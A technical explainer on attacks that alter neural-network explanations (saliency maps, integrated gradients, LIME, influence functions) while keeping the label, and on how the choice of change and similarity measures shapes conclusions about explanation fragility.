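# How attacks maximise change in neural-network explanations, and how the measure of change affects the verdict

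## Importance maps and what it means for one to be fragile

A neural network that classifies images returns a label but no reason for it. Many methods have been built to explain a prediction afterwards, usually by scoring how much each part of the input contributed to it. The parts might be pixels in a photograph, words in a review or fields in a loan application. The scores for one prediction form an importance map, also called a saliency map or an attribution. Doctors, lenders and auditors may use these maps to decide whether to trust a prediction.

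*Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile* (Ghorbani, Abid and Zou, 2017; published at AAAI 2019) showed that changes to an image too small for a person to notice can drastically alter its importance map while the label stays the same. The paper called such explanations fragile. The word implies that two maps differ by a lot, but there are many ways to measure that difference. The choice of measure affects which attacks succeed, which explanation methods look weak and how bad the problem seems.

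### From a label to a map of pixels

Our example is a network that labels microscope images of tissue "benign" or "malignant". Each image has 224 by 224 pixels with three colour values per pixel, so the input $x$ is a list of 150,528 numbers. From these, the network computes one score per label and predicts the label with the higher score. A last step, the softmax, converts the scores into probabilities by raising $e$ to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of the results. Scores of 4 for "malignant" and 1 for "benign" become probabilities of about 95% and 5%.

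Most explanation methods work on the score before the softmax, written $S(x)$ for the predicted label. The probability of "malignant" can rise because the score for "malignant" went up or because the score for "benign" went down, and a map of the probability mixes the two. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) gave this reason for using the score to generate images that maximise a class, and used the same score for its maps. *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization* (Mehrpanah, Gamba and Azizpour, 2026) instead explains the negative log-probability, because that quantity connects to the theory of how networks train.

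The gradient of $S$ with respect to the pixels is a list of slopes, one per input number. Each slope gives the rate at which the score would change if that number rose slightly and all the others stayed put. Simonyan and colleagues motivate its use with a linear model, $S(x) = w^\top x + b$, where the size of each weight in $w$ plainly measures how much its pixel matters. A deep network is not linear, but close to one particular image a linear function approximates it, and the gradient supplies the weights. The simple gradient map takes the absolute slope of each feature $j$ and divides by the total:

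$$I(x)_j = \frac{|\partial S(x)/\partial x_j|}{\sum_i |\partial S(x)/\partial x_i|}$$

For colour images, Simonyan and colleagues keep the largest of the three colour channels' absolute slopes at each pixel. One backward pass through the network computes the whole map.

### Integrated gradients, DeepLIFT and LIME

A slope describes how the score responds to small changes in one image, and the score may have levelled off there. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, illustrate this with a network of one variable, $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$, where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The output rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. At $x = 2$ the slope is zero, so the simple gradient gives $x$ no importance, although $x$ alone raised the output from 0 to 1.

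Their remedy, integrated gradients, needs a reference point $x'$, an input that stands for the absence of any evidence. For object recognition they suggest a black image. The method follows the straight line from $x'$ to $x$, averages the slopes along the way and multiplies by the distance travelled:

$$\mathrm{IG}_j(x) = (x_j - x'_j)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial S\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_j}\,d\alpha$$

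In the one-variable example, with the reference at 0, the slope is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second. The average slope is 1/2 and the distance is 2, so $x$ receives an importance of 1, which equals the rise in the output. The scores always add up to $S(x) - S(x')$, a property called completeness. In practice, programs approximate the integral with a sum over 20 to 300 points.

*Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) presents DeepLIFT, which also compares the image with a reference but uses a single backward pass. It records how much each neuron's activation differs between the two inputs, then works back layer by layer to divide the difference in the final score among the pixels, so that their shares add up to that difference. Where a neuron applies a nonlinear function to one input, the Rescale rule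 replaces the slope with $\Delta y/\Delta x$, the difference in the function's output divided by the difference in its input. In the example above, DeepLIFT also gives $x$ an importance of 1.

Both methods depend on the reference. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, use the function $x_1 x_2$ at the point (1, 1) as an example. Integrated gradients gives each variable 1/2 when the reference is (0, 0), but gives the first variable 0 and the second 1 when the reference is (1, 0). Both results are valid because they compare the point with different references. An attack study therefore has to hold the reference fixed, or the map could change even when the image doesn't.

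LIME does without gradients altogether. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, divide the image into super-pixels, which are connected patches of similar pixels, and grey out random selections of them. They run the network on each altered copy and fit a simple linear model $g$ to the results by minimising

$$\sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\big(f(z) - g(z')\big)^2$$

Here $f(z)$ is the network's probability for the label on the altered copy $z$, $z'$ lists which patches are present, and $\pi_x(z)$ gives more weight to copies closer to the original. A limit on the number of patches, ten in their image example, keeps the result readable. The weights of $g$ are the explanation. Because LIME draws its copies at random, two runs on the same unattacked image can give different explanations. Calling LIME fragile under attack therefore requires first measuring how much its explanations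 vary without one.

Some explanations score training examples instead of pixels. Influence functions, which Ghorbani and colleagues also attack, estimate how much the loss on one test image would change if a given training image were given more or less weight during training.

### Why the scores sum to one

Ghorbani and colleagues take the absolute values of the pixel scores and divide them by their total for every explanation method. Suppose three pixels have raw scores of 6, 3 and 1, and a small change to the image doubles them to 12, 6 and 2. Both sets normalise to 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 because the proportions are the same. Without normalisation, an attack could appear to succeed merely by making the whole gradient larger or smaller.

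Normalisation has two side effects. Any importance that one pixel loses must reappear in others, so an attack that lowers the importance of the most important region raises that of the rest of the image. A map from integrated gradients also no longer adds up to the difference in score or shows whether a pixel counted for or against the label. Sarpong and Commey's ten-item list of what a study should report therefore includes the scalar being explained, the reference, and any normalisation or removal of signs.

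### The perturbation budget

An attacker adds a perturbation $\delta$ to the image. The perturbation budget $\epsilon$ limits its size, most often in the maximum norm:

$$\|\delta\|_\infty = \max_j |\delta_j| \le \epsilon$$

Ordinary digital images store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255. A budget of 8 out of 255 lets the attacker move a value of 120 to anything from 112 to 128, a change of at most about 3% of the full range. The attacker may change all 150,528 values at once, raising some and lowering others. Ghorbani and colleagues chose the maximum norm because it tightly controls each value. A limit on the total squared change would allow a few pixels to change a great deal if the rest stayed the same.

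Whether a budget is small depends on the images. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, used a budget of 0.007, the size of the smallest step in an 8-bit image, to change the label that the network GoogLeNet gave to a photograph. For handwritten digits they allowed a quarter of the range, reasoning that those images are almost pure black and white and people can still read them.

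Goodfellow and colleagues also explained why such small perturbations are enough. In a linear model with $n$ inputs and weights of average size $m$, changing every input by $\epsilon$ in the harmful direction moves the score by $\epsilon m n$. The effect grows with the number of inputs even though each input still changes by only $\epsilon$, and images have very many inputs.

### Attacking the prediction and attacking the explanation

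The attack by Goodfellow and colleagues aims at the prediction. It succeeds when the network gives the tissue image the wrong label, and anyone who knows the right label can see the failure. An attack on the explanation leaves the label alone and changes the map. Ghorbani and colleagues write it as a search for the perturbation that solves

$$\max_{\delta}\; D\big(I(x),\, I(x+\delta)\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon \;\text{ and }\; \mathrm{label}(x+\delta) = \mathrm{label}(x)$$

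where $D$ is some function that grows as the two explanations move apart. In a linear model this search finds nothing when the map is the simple gradient, because the gradient is the same weight vector $w$ at every image. The same model can be badly exposed to attacks on its predictions, so resistance to one kind of attack is no guarantee against the other.

They similarly define an interpretation as fragile if someone can produce an image that looks the same as the original to a viewer and gets the same label from the network, but receives a "substantially different interpretation".

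The formal problem uses the bound $\epsilon$ on the size of the change as a proxy for whether two images look the same to a person. Even when they do, the network may treat them very differently. In *Rethinking Robustness*, Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025) added uniform noise between −0.05 and 0.05 to an image, and the network misclassified about half of the noisy copies. They argue that a fair test of an explanation method should compare only images that the network treats alike.

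Requiring only that the label stay the same is a weak condition. If the scores for "malignant" and "benign" move from 4 and 1 to 2.1 and 2.0, the probability of "malignant" falls from 95% to about 52%, but the label doesn't change. A different map might be quite accurate for such an uncertain prediction. Kiourti and colleagues would therefore also require the score of the predicted label to stay within a set distance of its original value.

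*The explanations differ substantially.* Here the definition supplies neither a unit nor a threshold. Consider a row of eight pixels with an original map and two maps that an attack might produce:

| Pixel | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.44 | 0.02 | 0.44 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Shifted | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.44 | 0.02 | 0.44 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
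| Spread | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.22 | 0.04 | 0.22 | 0.04 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

One way to measure change is to count how many of the original map's two most important pixels are still in the top two. Neither is in the shifted map and both are in the spread map, so by this measure the first appears completely changed and the second unchanged. Another way is to measure how far the map's centre moves, where the centre is the average position weighted by importance. It moves by 0.84 pixels in the shifted map and by 1.20 in the spread map, which reverses the order. The centre can also miss a change, because it does not move if importance leaves one spot in the middle of an image for two spots at equal distances on either side. The claim that either map is "substantially different" is therefore neither true nor false until someone chooses a function to measure the change.

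### What the attack maximises and what the evaluation reports

A study of fragility has to choose a function for comparing explanations at two points. The attack maximises the change function $D$, and the evaluator then computes a similarity measure to report how alike the two explanations are. Ghorbani and colleagues use different functions for the two. Their attacks on pixel maps lower the importance of the top pixels, move the centre of the map or draw importance into a chosen region, while their main results report the overlap of the top pixels and the agreement between the two rankings.

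The reason is partly that an attack that climbs a gradient needs a function that responds to tiny changes in the map. The number of pixels still in the top thousand doesn't, because it stays constant and then jumps. An evaluator can use any measure, since it only has to be computed once. Kiourti and colleagues list several in current use, including the sum of absolute differences, Euclidean distance, top-$k$ overlap, and the Spearman and Kendall rank correlations. *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (2026) states its axioms in terms of a non-negative dissimilarity between explanations, which nearly all distances would satisfy.

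The difference between the measure an attack maximises and the measure an evaluator reports limits what a result can prove. If an attack maximises the movement of the centre and the evaluator reports top-$k$ overlap, the reported overlap is not the lowest that the budget allows, because the search was not designed to lower it. A map that changes little has been shown to withstand only one search with one change function. A large reported change is firmer evidence, since anyone can check the perturbed image, but it shows change only by the reported measure.

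Which sense of fragility matters depends on how the reader uses the map. Ghorbani and colleagues describe a clinician who uses the map of a malignant image to decide where to take a biopsy. A one-pixel shift in the map is harmless for this purpose, even if it replaces every pixel on the list of top pixels. But if much of the importance moves to another part of the tissue, the clinician could take the biopsy from the wrong place.

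An auditor may need to know exactly which words an explanation ranks as most important, in order to spot any that should not matter. Ribeiro and colleagues used LIME to explain a text classifier that separated messages about Christianity from messages about atheism with 94% accuracy. LIME showed that the classifier relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either topic. If a small edit to the message pushed those words out of the explanation, the auditor could approve a classifier that still depended on them, even if the new top words stood next to the old ones in the message. Checking the classifier's accuracy would not reveal the attack, because the edit leaves the label unchanged.

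## How an attack searches for the largest change

An attacker wants the image $x'$ with the largest $D(x, x')$, the change function applied to the importance maps of the original image $x$ and of $x'$. The new image must stay within the budget $\epsilon$ of the original and keep its label. There are far too many such images to try them all. Even if the attacker only moved each value up or down by the full budget, there would be $2^{150{,}528}$ versions of the tissue image to try. Attackers therefore search locally. They start at the original image, work out which small changes raise $D$, make those changes and repeat. This search can stop well short of the true maximum, so its result is only a lower bound on how much the explanation can change.

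### The iterative algorithm

Ghorbani and colleagues start at $x^0 = x$. Each iteration $p$ begins with a step of size $\alpha$:

$$x^p = x^{p-1} + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x D(x, x^{p-1})\big)$$

The gradient lists how fast $D$ rises with each pixel value. The sign function replaces each slope with +1, 0 or −1, so every value with a non-zero slope moves by exactly $\alpha$. The step ignores the sizes of the slopes because the maximum norm limits each value's change separately. A small step $\delta$ changes $D$ by about $\sum_j g_j \delta_j$, where $g_j$ is the slope for value $j$. If no value may move by more than $\alpha$, this sum is largest when every value moves by the full $\alpha$ in the direction that raises $D$. Goodfellow and colleagues used a single step of the same form to attack predicted labels.

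The algorithm then clips the result, moving any value outside the budget to the nearest value inside it. With a budget of 8, a pixel that started at 120 and has reached 128.5 goes back to 128. Ghorbani and colleagues run 300 iterations with steps of 0.5, so a value can reach the edge of its range in 16 steps. The remaining steps are useful because the slopes change along the way, so a value that has reached the top of its range may need to come down again.

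After the last iteration, the algorithm discards every image on the path whose label differs from the original image's label and returns the remaining image with the largest $D$. It ignores labels when choosing the direction of each step, so the path may cross into a region with another label and come back. Images after its return can still be chosen. If all 300 images have a new label, the attack fails.

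### The top-k function

The top-k attack uses

$$D(x, x') = -\sum_{i \in B} I(x')_i$$

where $B$ contains the $k$ features with the highest scores in the original map. The set stays fixed during the search. Since the map sums to one, $-D$ is the share of importance that the original top features still hold. Nothing else affects the function. The lost importance may go to neighbouring pixels or to the far corner of the image, and the top features may change order among themselves.

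The top $k$ features' share of the total score can fall without any of them leaving the top $k$. Take $k = 2$ and four pixels with scores of 0.4, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.1. A change to 0.3, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.2 cuts the share of the first two pixels from 0.8 to 0.6, but both stay in the top two. If the scores start at 0.26, 0.26, 0.24 and 0.24, a change to 0.24, 0.24, 0.26 and 0.26 replaces both, although their share falls only from 0.52 to 0.48.

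Gu, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *Certified Interpretability Robustness for Class Activation Mapping*, therefore change the last line of the algorithm to return the image whose map shares the fewest top pixels with the original. Their maps score regions of an image by a weighted sum of activations in the network's last convolutional layer. For one picture of a "no entry" sign, with $k = 15$, the attack left 14 of the top pixels in place at a budget of 0.002 and 3 at 0.07.

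A function of two features is simple enough to follow a step by hand. Let

$$S(x) = \frac{x_1^2 + x_2^2}{2}$$

The slopes of $S$ are $x_1$ and $x_2$, so at the point (0.52, 0.48) the normalised map is also (0.52, 0.48). With $k = 1$, the set $B$ contains only the first feature, and $D = -x_1/(x_1 + x_2)$. The slopes of $D$ are −0.48 for $x_1$ and +0.52 for $x_2$. One step of 0.05 lowers $x_1$ and raises $x_2$, giving (0.47, 0.53). The second feature is now the most important, although $S$ has risen only from 0.2504 to 0.2509.

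By top-1 intersection, this explanation has changed completely. But the two features were nearly tied, and only 5% of the importance moved from one to the other. The gap between them was 0.04, and each unit of movement in this direction closes it by 2, so a step of 0.02 would have produced a tie. From (0.90, 0.10), where the gap is 0.80, a tie would take a step of 0.40. The original step of 0.05 would lead only to (0.85, 0.15), where the first feature is still far ahead.

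Gu and colleagues make a similar point about real maps. If the features in places $k$ and $k+1$ have almost the same score, swapping them leaves the map fairly accurate. They propose a looser test, in which the original top $k$ features only have to stay within some longer list.

### The mass-centre function

The mass-centre attack treats importance as weight spread over the image and looks for the largest movement of the balance point. If $I(x)_{i,j}$ is the importance of the pixel in column $i$ and row $j$, then

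$$C(x) = \sum_{i,j} I(x)_{i,j}\,(i, j), \qquad D(x, x') = \|C(x') - C(x)\|_2$$

The result is a distance in pixels. Moving a share $m$ of the importance over a distance $d$ shifts the centre by $m \times d$, so moving a tenth of the importance 100 pixels counts as much as moving all of it 10 pixels. The measure favours perturbations that make some importance appear far from the rest, even if most of the original map stays in place. Movements in opposite directions cancel out.

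The function also has no well-defined slope at the original image, because $D$ is a distance and equals zero until the centre moves. A program therefore needs some other way to take the first step, such as starting from a slightly noisy copy. The top-k function doesn't have this problem.

### The angle between two maps

Mehrpanah and colleagues compare the directions of two maps. They treat each map as one long vector $e(x)$, keep the signs of the scores and scale the vector to length one, so that its squared entries sum to one. Their attack solves

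$$\max_{\|\delta\|_2 \le \epsilon}\; \left\| \frac{e(x)}{\|e(x)\|} - \frac{e(x')}{\|e(x')\|} \right\| - \gamma\,\|l - l'\|$$

where $x' = x + \delta$, and $l$ and $l'$ list the log-probabilities of all labels before and after the perturbation. For two vectors of length one at an angle $\alpha$, the squared distance is $2 - 2\cos\alpha = 4\sin^2(\alpha/2)$, so the first term equals $2\sin(\alpha/2)$. It is 0 for maps that point the same way, about 1.41 for maps at right angles and 2 for opposite maps. Maps without negative scores can't exceed 1.41. Multiplying a whole map by a constant has no effect. All features count, so many small differences across the image add up, but their positions don't matter.

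The second term penalises changes to the network's outputs. Mehrpanah and colleagues set $\gamma$ to 0.0001, reasoning that images have far more dimensions than there are labels. At that setting, the penalty for a change of length 1 in the log-probabilities cancels the gain from turning the map by about 0.006 degrees. The penalty therefore does little to restrain the search, and the formula has no separate requirement that the label stay the same.

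The study's attack takes ten steps of size 0.01 and stays within a distance of 1 from an image with standardised pixel values. The study reports the largest change the attack finds as the network's sensitivity. The search therefore maximises the same measure that the study reports, although ten steps may still miss a larger change.

The three functions disagree about the eight-pixel maps from the previous section:

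| | Shifted map | Spread map |
|---|---|---|
| Share left in the original top two | 0.04 | 0.44 |
| Movement of the centre, in pixels | 0.84 | 1.20 |
| Distance between unit-length maps | 1.35 | 0.68 |

An attacker who could produce either map would choose the shifted one to maximise the top-k function or the unit-length distance, and the spread one to maximise the mass-centre function.

The choice also matters in trained networks. In *Provable Robust Saliency-based Explanations*, Chen, Guo and colleagues (2022) ran two attacks on the same networks. One maximised the squared distance between the maps. The other, a ranking attack, minimised the sum of the gaps between each top feature and each of the rest, $\sum_{i \in B}\sum_{j \notin B}(I_i - I_j)$. On a set of brain networks called ADHD, 81% of the top 50 features stayed in the top 50 under the squared-distance attack, but only 46% did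 under the ranking attack. On the CIFAR-10 images, the figures were 68% and 67%. An evaluator who tried only the squared-distance attack would have found the ADHD explanations fairly stable.

For maps that sum to one, the ranking attack is equivalent to the top-k attack. If the original top $k$ of $n$ features hold a share $T$ of the importance, the sum of the gaps is $nT - k$, so lowering the sum lowers $T$, and vice versa. Chen and colleagues attack raw, signed gradients, for which the sum of the gaps also depends on the total of all the scores.

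### Why ReLU networks give the search no direction

All three functions depend on the importance map, which in the simplest case is itself a gradient. To find out how $D$ responds to a pixel, the attacker must therefore differentiate a second time. In a network with ReLU activations, this usually gives zero. As Sarpong and Commey explain, the prediction is piecewise linear, so the attribution is piecewise constant. It stays the same within each linear piece and jumps at the joins, so the second derivatives are zero inside the pieces and undefined at the joins. Because the sign of zero is zero, the iterative algorithm never leaves the original image.

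A gradient-based search can miss a nearby point where the explanation changes sharply. For example, let $S(x) = 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - 0.5) + x_2$. At $x_1 = 0.49$ the slopes are 0 and 1, so $x_2$ has all the importance. At $x_1 = 0.51$ they are 2 and 1, so $x_1$ has two thirds of it. Moving $x_1$ by 0.02 therefore changes the top feature but raises $S$ by only 0.02. The search can't detect this from $x_1 = 0.49$, because the gradient of the explanation map is zero there.

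Integrated gradients avoid part of the problem because they multiply the average slope by the pixel's distance from the reference, which changes with the pixel's value. But the ordinary derivative still leaves out the effect of the joins.

The usual remedy is to run the search on a copy of the network in which softplus replaces ReLU:

$$\mathrm{softplus}_\beta(x) = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\left(1 + e^{\beta x}\right)$$

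Softplus replaces ReLU's corner with a smooth curve. Its slope rises from 0 to 1, and its second derivative peaks at $\beta/4$ at the corner. In the example with $\beta = 10$, the slope for $x_1$ at 0.49 is 0.95 and grows at a rate of about 5 per unit, so the attacker can tell that raising $x_1$ will increase the slope. A larger $\beta$ follows ReLU more closely but makes corners further away harder to detect. At $x_1 = 0.3$, the slope grows at a rate of about 2 per unit for $\beta = 10$ and practically zero for $\beta = 100$.

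Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, use both ends of this range by raising $\beta$ from 10 to 100 during the search. If the search has $T$ steps, the value at step $t$ is

$$\beta(t) = 10 \cdot \left(\frac{100}{10}\right)^{t/T}$$

and halfway through it is about 32. They found that this gave slightly better results than a fixed $\beta$ but was not essential.

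The softplus copy's explanations differ from the original network's. In the example with $\beta = 10$, the copy's map at 0.49 gives $x_1$ almost half the importance, while the ReLU map gives it none. The attacker must therefore check the final image on the original network, as Dombrowski and colleagues do. Ghorbani and colleagues also compute their gradients with softplus, and report that the resulting images work against the original ReLU network. A failed attack is harder to interpret, because the explanation may be stable or the copy's gradients may have misdirected the search.

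Mehrpanah and colleagues avoid the substitution by explaining log-probabilities instead of scores. The log-probability of label $i$ is $l_i = z_i - \log\sum_k e^{z_k}$, where $z_k$ is the score of label $k$. Its gradient is

$$\nabla l_i = \nabla z_i - \sum_k p_k \nabla z_k$$

Within a linear piece, each $\nabla z_k$ is constant, but the probabilities $p_k$ still change with the image. The second derivatives are therefore nonzero, so the attack can run on the network people actually use. It also attacks a different explanation from the usual map of the score.

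This method needs at least three labels. For the tissue network, with two labels, the gradient reduces to

$$\nabla l_{\text{malignant}} = (1 - p)\,\big(\nabla z_{\text{malignant}} - \nabla z_{\text{benign}}\big)$$

where $p$ is the probability of "malignant". Within a linear piece only the factor $1 - p$ varies, so the map changes in length but not in direction, and the angle stays at zero. With three or more labels the direction can change, because the other labels' probabilities determine how much each of their gradients contributes. Even then the gradient carries no information about the joins ahead.

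### Keeping the label or keeping every output

Ghorbani and colleagues require only that the label stay the same. Dombrowski and colleagues, whose 2019 attack pulls the map towards a chosen target, add a penalty $\gamma\,\|g(x') - g(x)\|^2$ on any change in the network's output $g$. In their tests on 100 images for each explanation method, no label changed and the vector of class probabilities typically moved by about 0.001. The fall from 95% to 52% in the tissue example would move it by about 0.6.

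*Towards Robust Explanations for Deep Neural Networks* (Dombrowski, Anders and colleagues, 2020) draws the same contrast between keeping the classification result and keeping all class scores. Chen and colleagues define the attack with a fixed label, then limit the change in all outputs when they analyse how many steps an attacker needs. They find that such constraints make the attack harder.

The stricter condition partly addresses the objection by Kiourti and colleagues that tests of explanations largely ignore differences in the model's outputs. If the probabilities have barely changed, a loss of confidence cannot account for a new map. The condition also suits software that shows a probability beside the label, where a fall to 52% might reveal the attack. If people see only the label, an attacker doesn't need to keep the probabilities steady, and a test that requires this may understate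 the danger.

An image that keeps all the outputs nearly constant also keeps the label, unless two labels are almost tied. An attack that succeeds under this stricter condition therefore also succeeds when only the label has to stay the same. If the attack fails, a larger change in the explanation may still be possible when only the label is kept.

### Attacking a ranking of training images

With influence functions, the attacker has a ranking of training images to change instead of a map of pixels. The direct way to measure a training example's effect on a prediction is to retrain the network without it, but this is usually too expensive, as *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) explains. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, estimate the effect without retraining. For a training example $z_i$ and a test example $z_t$,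 the influence is

$$\mathcal{I}(z_i, z_t) = -\nabla_\theta L(z_t, \hat\theta)^\top H^{-1}\, \nabla_\theta L(z_i, \hat\theta)$$

Here $L$ is the loss, $\hat\theta$ is the vector of trained parameters, and $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss with respect to those parameters. Giving $z_i$ slightly more weight in training moves the parameters in the direction $-H^{-1}\nabla_\theta L(z_i, \hat\theta)$, and the remaining factor converts that movement into a change in the test loss. A negative influence means that extra weight on the example would lower the test loss, so the example is helpful. Koh and Liang derive the formula for a loss that is smooth and strictly convex in the parameters, but find that it still gives useful estimates for some networks that don't meet these assumptions.

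Only $\nabla_\theta L(z_t, \hat\theta)$ depends on the test image, so an attacker can compute the rest once and keep it. Ghorbani and colleagues approximate the influence as a linear function of the pixels and take one step of the full budget. They aim it at the three most influential training images, $z_{(1)}$ to $z_{(3)}$:

$$\delta = -\epsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\left(\sum_{i=1}^{3} \nabla_{x_t} \nabla_\theta L(z_t, \hat\theta)^\top H^{-1}\, \nabla_\theta L(z_{(i)}, \hat\theta)\right)$$

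This version comes from a footnote, but the paper's main text implies the opposite sign. Under Koh and Liang's convention, the footnote's sign makes helpful images less helpful. The step is optimal only for the linear approximation, and the formula does not ensure that the label stays the same.

For the test, Ghorbani and colleagues took an Inception v3 network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They froze everything except the last layer and trained that layer on 1,000 images to tell roses from sunflowers. The network reached 97.5% accuracy on validation images. They computed influence for the last layer only, which made the exact calculation feasible, and backpropagated the gradient from there to the pixels.

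A network trained this way is in effect a logistic regression on fixed features. With labels $y = \pm 1$, features $h$, and $p$ as the probability that the network gives to an image's true label, Koh and Liang's formula becomes

$$\mathcal{I}(z_i, z_t) = -\,y_t\, y_i\,(1 - p_t)(1 - p_i)\; h_t^\top H^{-1} h_i$$

The factor $1 - p_t$ is the same for every training image. A perturbation that only made the network more confident about the test image would shrink all the influences without changing their order. A drop in the influence of the top three images therefore doesn't prove that the ranking has changed. The ranking can change only if the features $h_t$ change. These features vary with the pixels even within one linear piece of a ReLU network, so this attack works without softplus.

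Ghorbani and colleagues found that the attack changed the ranking of influential training images. In one case the network became more confident in the correct label, sunflower, but the most influential images switched from sunflowers and yellow petals to pink and red roses. Over 200 test images with a budget of 8, an average of only 2 of the 5 most influential images stayed in the top 5, and the influences before and after the attack were essentially uncorrelated. The top of the list was not random, however, because two unrelated rankings of 1,000 images would share an average of only 0.025 images in their top 5. Moving every pixel up or down at random, with a slightly larger budget of about 10, left an average rank correlation of 0.8. Most of the change therefore came from the direction of the perturbation, though random noise also changed the ranking a little.

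Attackers can also interfere before anyone submits a test image. *Influence-based Attributions can be Manipulated* (Yadav, Wu and Chaudhuri, 2024) shows that an adversary can systematically tamper with influence scores for logistic regression on features from a ResNet image network. *Adversarial Attacks on Data Attribution* (2024) studies attackers who alter the training set. Changing one of $n$ training examples shifts the influence of each of the others by an amount on the order of $1/n$. An attacker who controls the test image avoids this $1/n$ scaling, because one perturbation changes a factor in every influence score at once.

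## Attacks that impose a chosen explanation

An attacker who only wants to change an explanation can accept any map that differs enough from the original, but other attackers need a particular map. Dombrowski and colleagues' 2020 paper gives two examples from credit scoring. A lender that discriminates by race or sex may want explanations that hide it. A rejected applicant trying to overturn the decision may want an explanation in which race or sex appears to have decided the case.

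A targeted attack therefore succeeds when the explanation ends up close to a target. Let $h$ be the original map, $h^t$ the target and $h'$ the map after the attack. Distances between them obey

$$\|h' - h\| \;\ge\; \|h^t - h\| - \|h' - h^t\|$$

so a map that ends close to a distant target must have changed a lot. But an attack can also miss its target and still change the map completely. A failed targeted attack is therefore poor evidence that an explanation is stable.

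### Moving importance into a chosen region

The simplest target is a region of the image. Ghorbani and colleagues use the change function

$$D(x, x') = \sum_{i \in A} I(x')_i$$

where $A$ is the set of pixels in the region. The rest of their iterative algorithm stays the same. Here $D$ is the share of all importance that lies in the region. The top-k attack is a special case, in which $A$ contains every pixel outside the original top $k$. In the eight-pixel example, an attacker who wants importance in pixels 7 and 8 starts with a share of 0.04. The shifted map leaves it at 0.04 and the spread map raises it to 0.40.

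Ghorbani and colleagues illustrate the attack with a photograph that the network correctly labels "trailer truck". They chose the cloud above the truck as the target region and outlined it with a program that divides images into superpixels. With a budget of 8, the attack moved the focus of the explanation maps from the truck to the cloud for simple gradients, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT. A person who saw these maps would conclude that the network uses the sky to recognise trucks.

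They report no averages for this attack, because it aims at a change in meaning and needs a target area in each image. Choosing 512 meaningful regions by hand would take a lot of work, but a program could pick a random superpixel in each image and record its share of the importance before and after the attack. The share before the attack is a necessary baseline, since a region that covers a fifth of the image holds about a fifth of the importance in an evenly spread map. Without such figures, the truck and a few similar pictures show that the attack can work but not how often it does.

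### Copying the map of another image

Dombrowski and colleagues (2019) choose a value for every pixel of the map. Their attack minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \|h(x') - h^t\|^2 + \gamma\,\|g(x') - g(x)\|^2$$

The first term is the squared distance between the explanation and the target map, and the second is the previous section's penalty on changed outputs. The formula has no perturbation budget. The program clips the pixels to the valid range after each step, but this still allows large changes, so the researchers have to check afterwards that the new image resembles the original.

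Each run used two ImageNet images drawn at random, so nobody had to judge images by eye to choose a target. The explanation of one image became the target, and the attack perturbed the other image until its explanation matched. The experiment covered 100 images per explanation method on VGG-16, an image classifier, mostly with 1,500 steps per image.

The study covers six explanation methods, including the gradient and integrated gradients. Gradient × input multiplies the gradient for each pixel by that pixel's value. Guided backpropagation computes a gradient but sets negative values to zero each time it passes back through a nonlinear function. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) gives the predicted label a relevance of one, then divides that relevance among the neurons of each earlier layer according to their contributions. Pattern attribution multiplies the network's weights by patterns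 learned from training images before propagating backwards.

### Three ways to measure closeness to a target

Dombrowski and colleagues report three similarity measures. The mean squared error averages the squared differences between two maps over their $n$ pixels:

$$\mathrm{MSE}(h, h') = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i}(h_i - h'_i)^2$$

The mean squared error is zero for identical maps and otherwise depends on the scale of the scores. A map of 224 by 224 pixels that sums to one has an average score of about 0.00002, and the square of that is about $4 \times 10^{-10}$, so an error of $10^{-9}$ between two such maps is large. For the same reason, the attack has to multiply the map term in its loss by $10^{11}$.

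The Pearson correlation doesn't depend on scale. It compares how far each pixel lies above or below the average of its own map:

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (h_i - \bar h)(h'_i - \bar h')}{\sqrt{\sum_i (h_i - \bar h)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (h'_i - \bar h')^2}}$$

The correlation is 1 if one map is a rescaled copy of the other, about 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is high exactly where the other is low. Neither the correlation nor the squared error depends on where pixels lie in the image, so shuffling the pixels of both maps in the same way leaves both measures unchanged.

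Structural similarity (SSIM) compares small windows at the same position in both maps and averages the results. For windows $a$ and $b$ it is

$$\mathrm{SSIM}(a, b) = \frac{2\mu_a\mu_b + c_1}{\mu_a^2 + \mu_b^2 + c_1} \;\times\; \frac{2\sigma_{ab} + c_2}{\sigma_a^2 + \sigma_b^2 + c_2}$$

where $\mu$ is the average in a window, $\sigma^2$ the variance and $\sigma_{ab}$ the covariance. The result is high if both windows are about equally bright and have the same pattern. *eXIAA* (2025), which presents an attack without a target, gives the range as −1 to 1 and notes that most users clip it to 0 to 1.

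The constants $c_1$ and $c_2$ prevent division by numbers close to zero. They are usually $(0.01L)^2$ and $(0.03L)^2$, where $L$ is the range of possible values. With $L = 1$, $c_1$ would be 0.0001, far larger than the squared averages of a map that sums to one. The constants would then outweigh the other terms in the formula, and almost any two maps would score close to 1, so the evaluator has to set $L$ to suit the maps.

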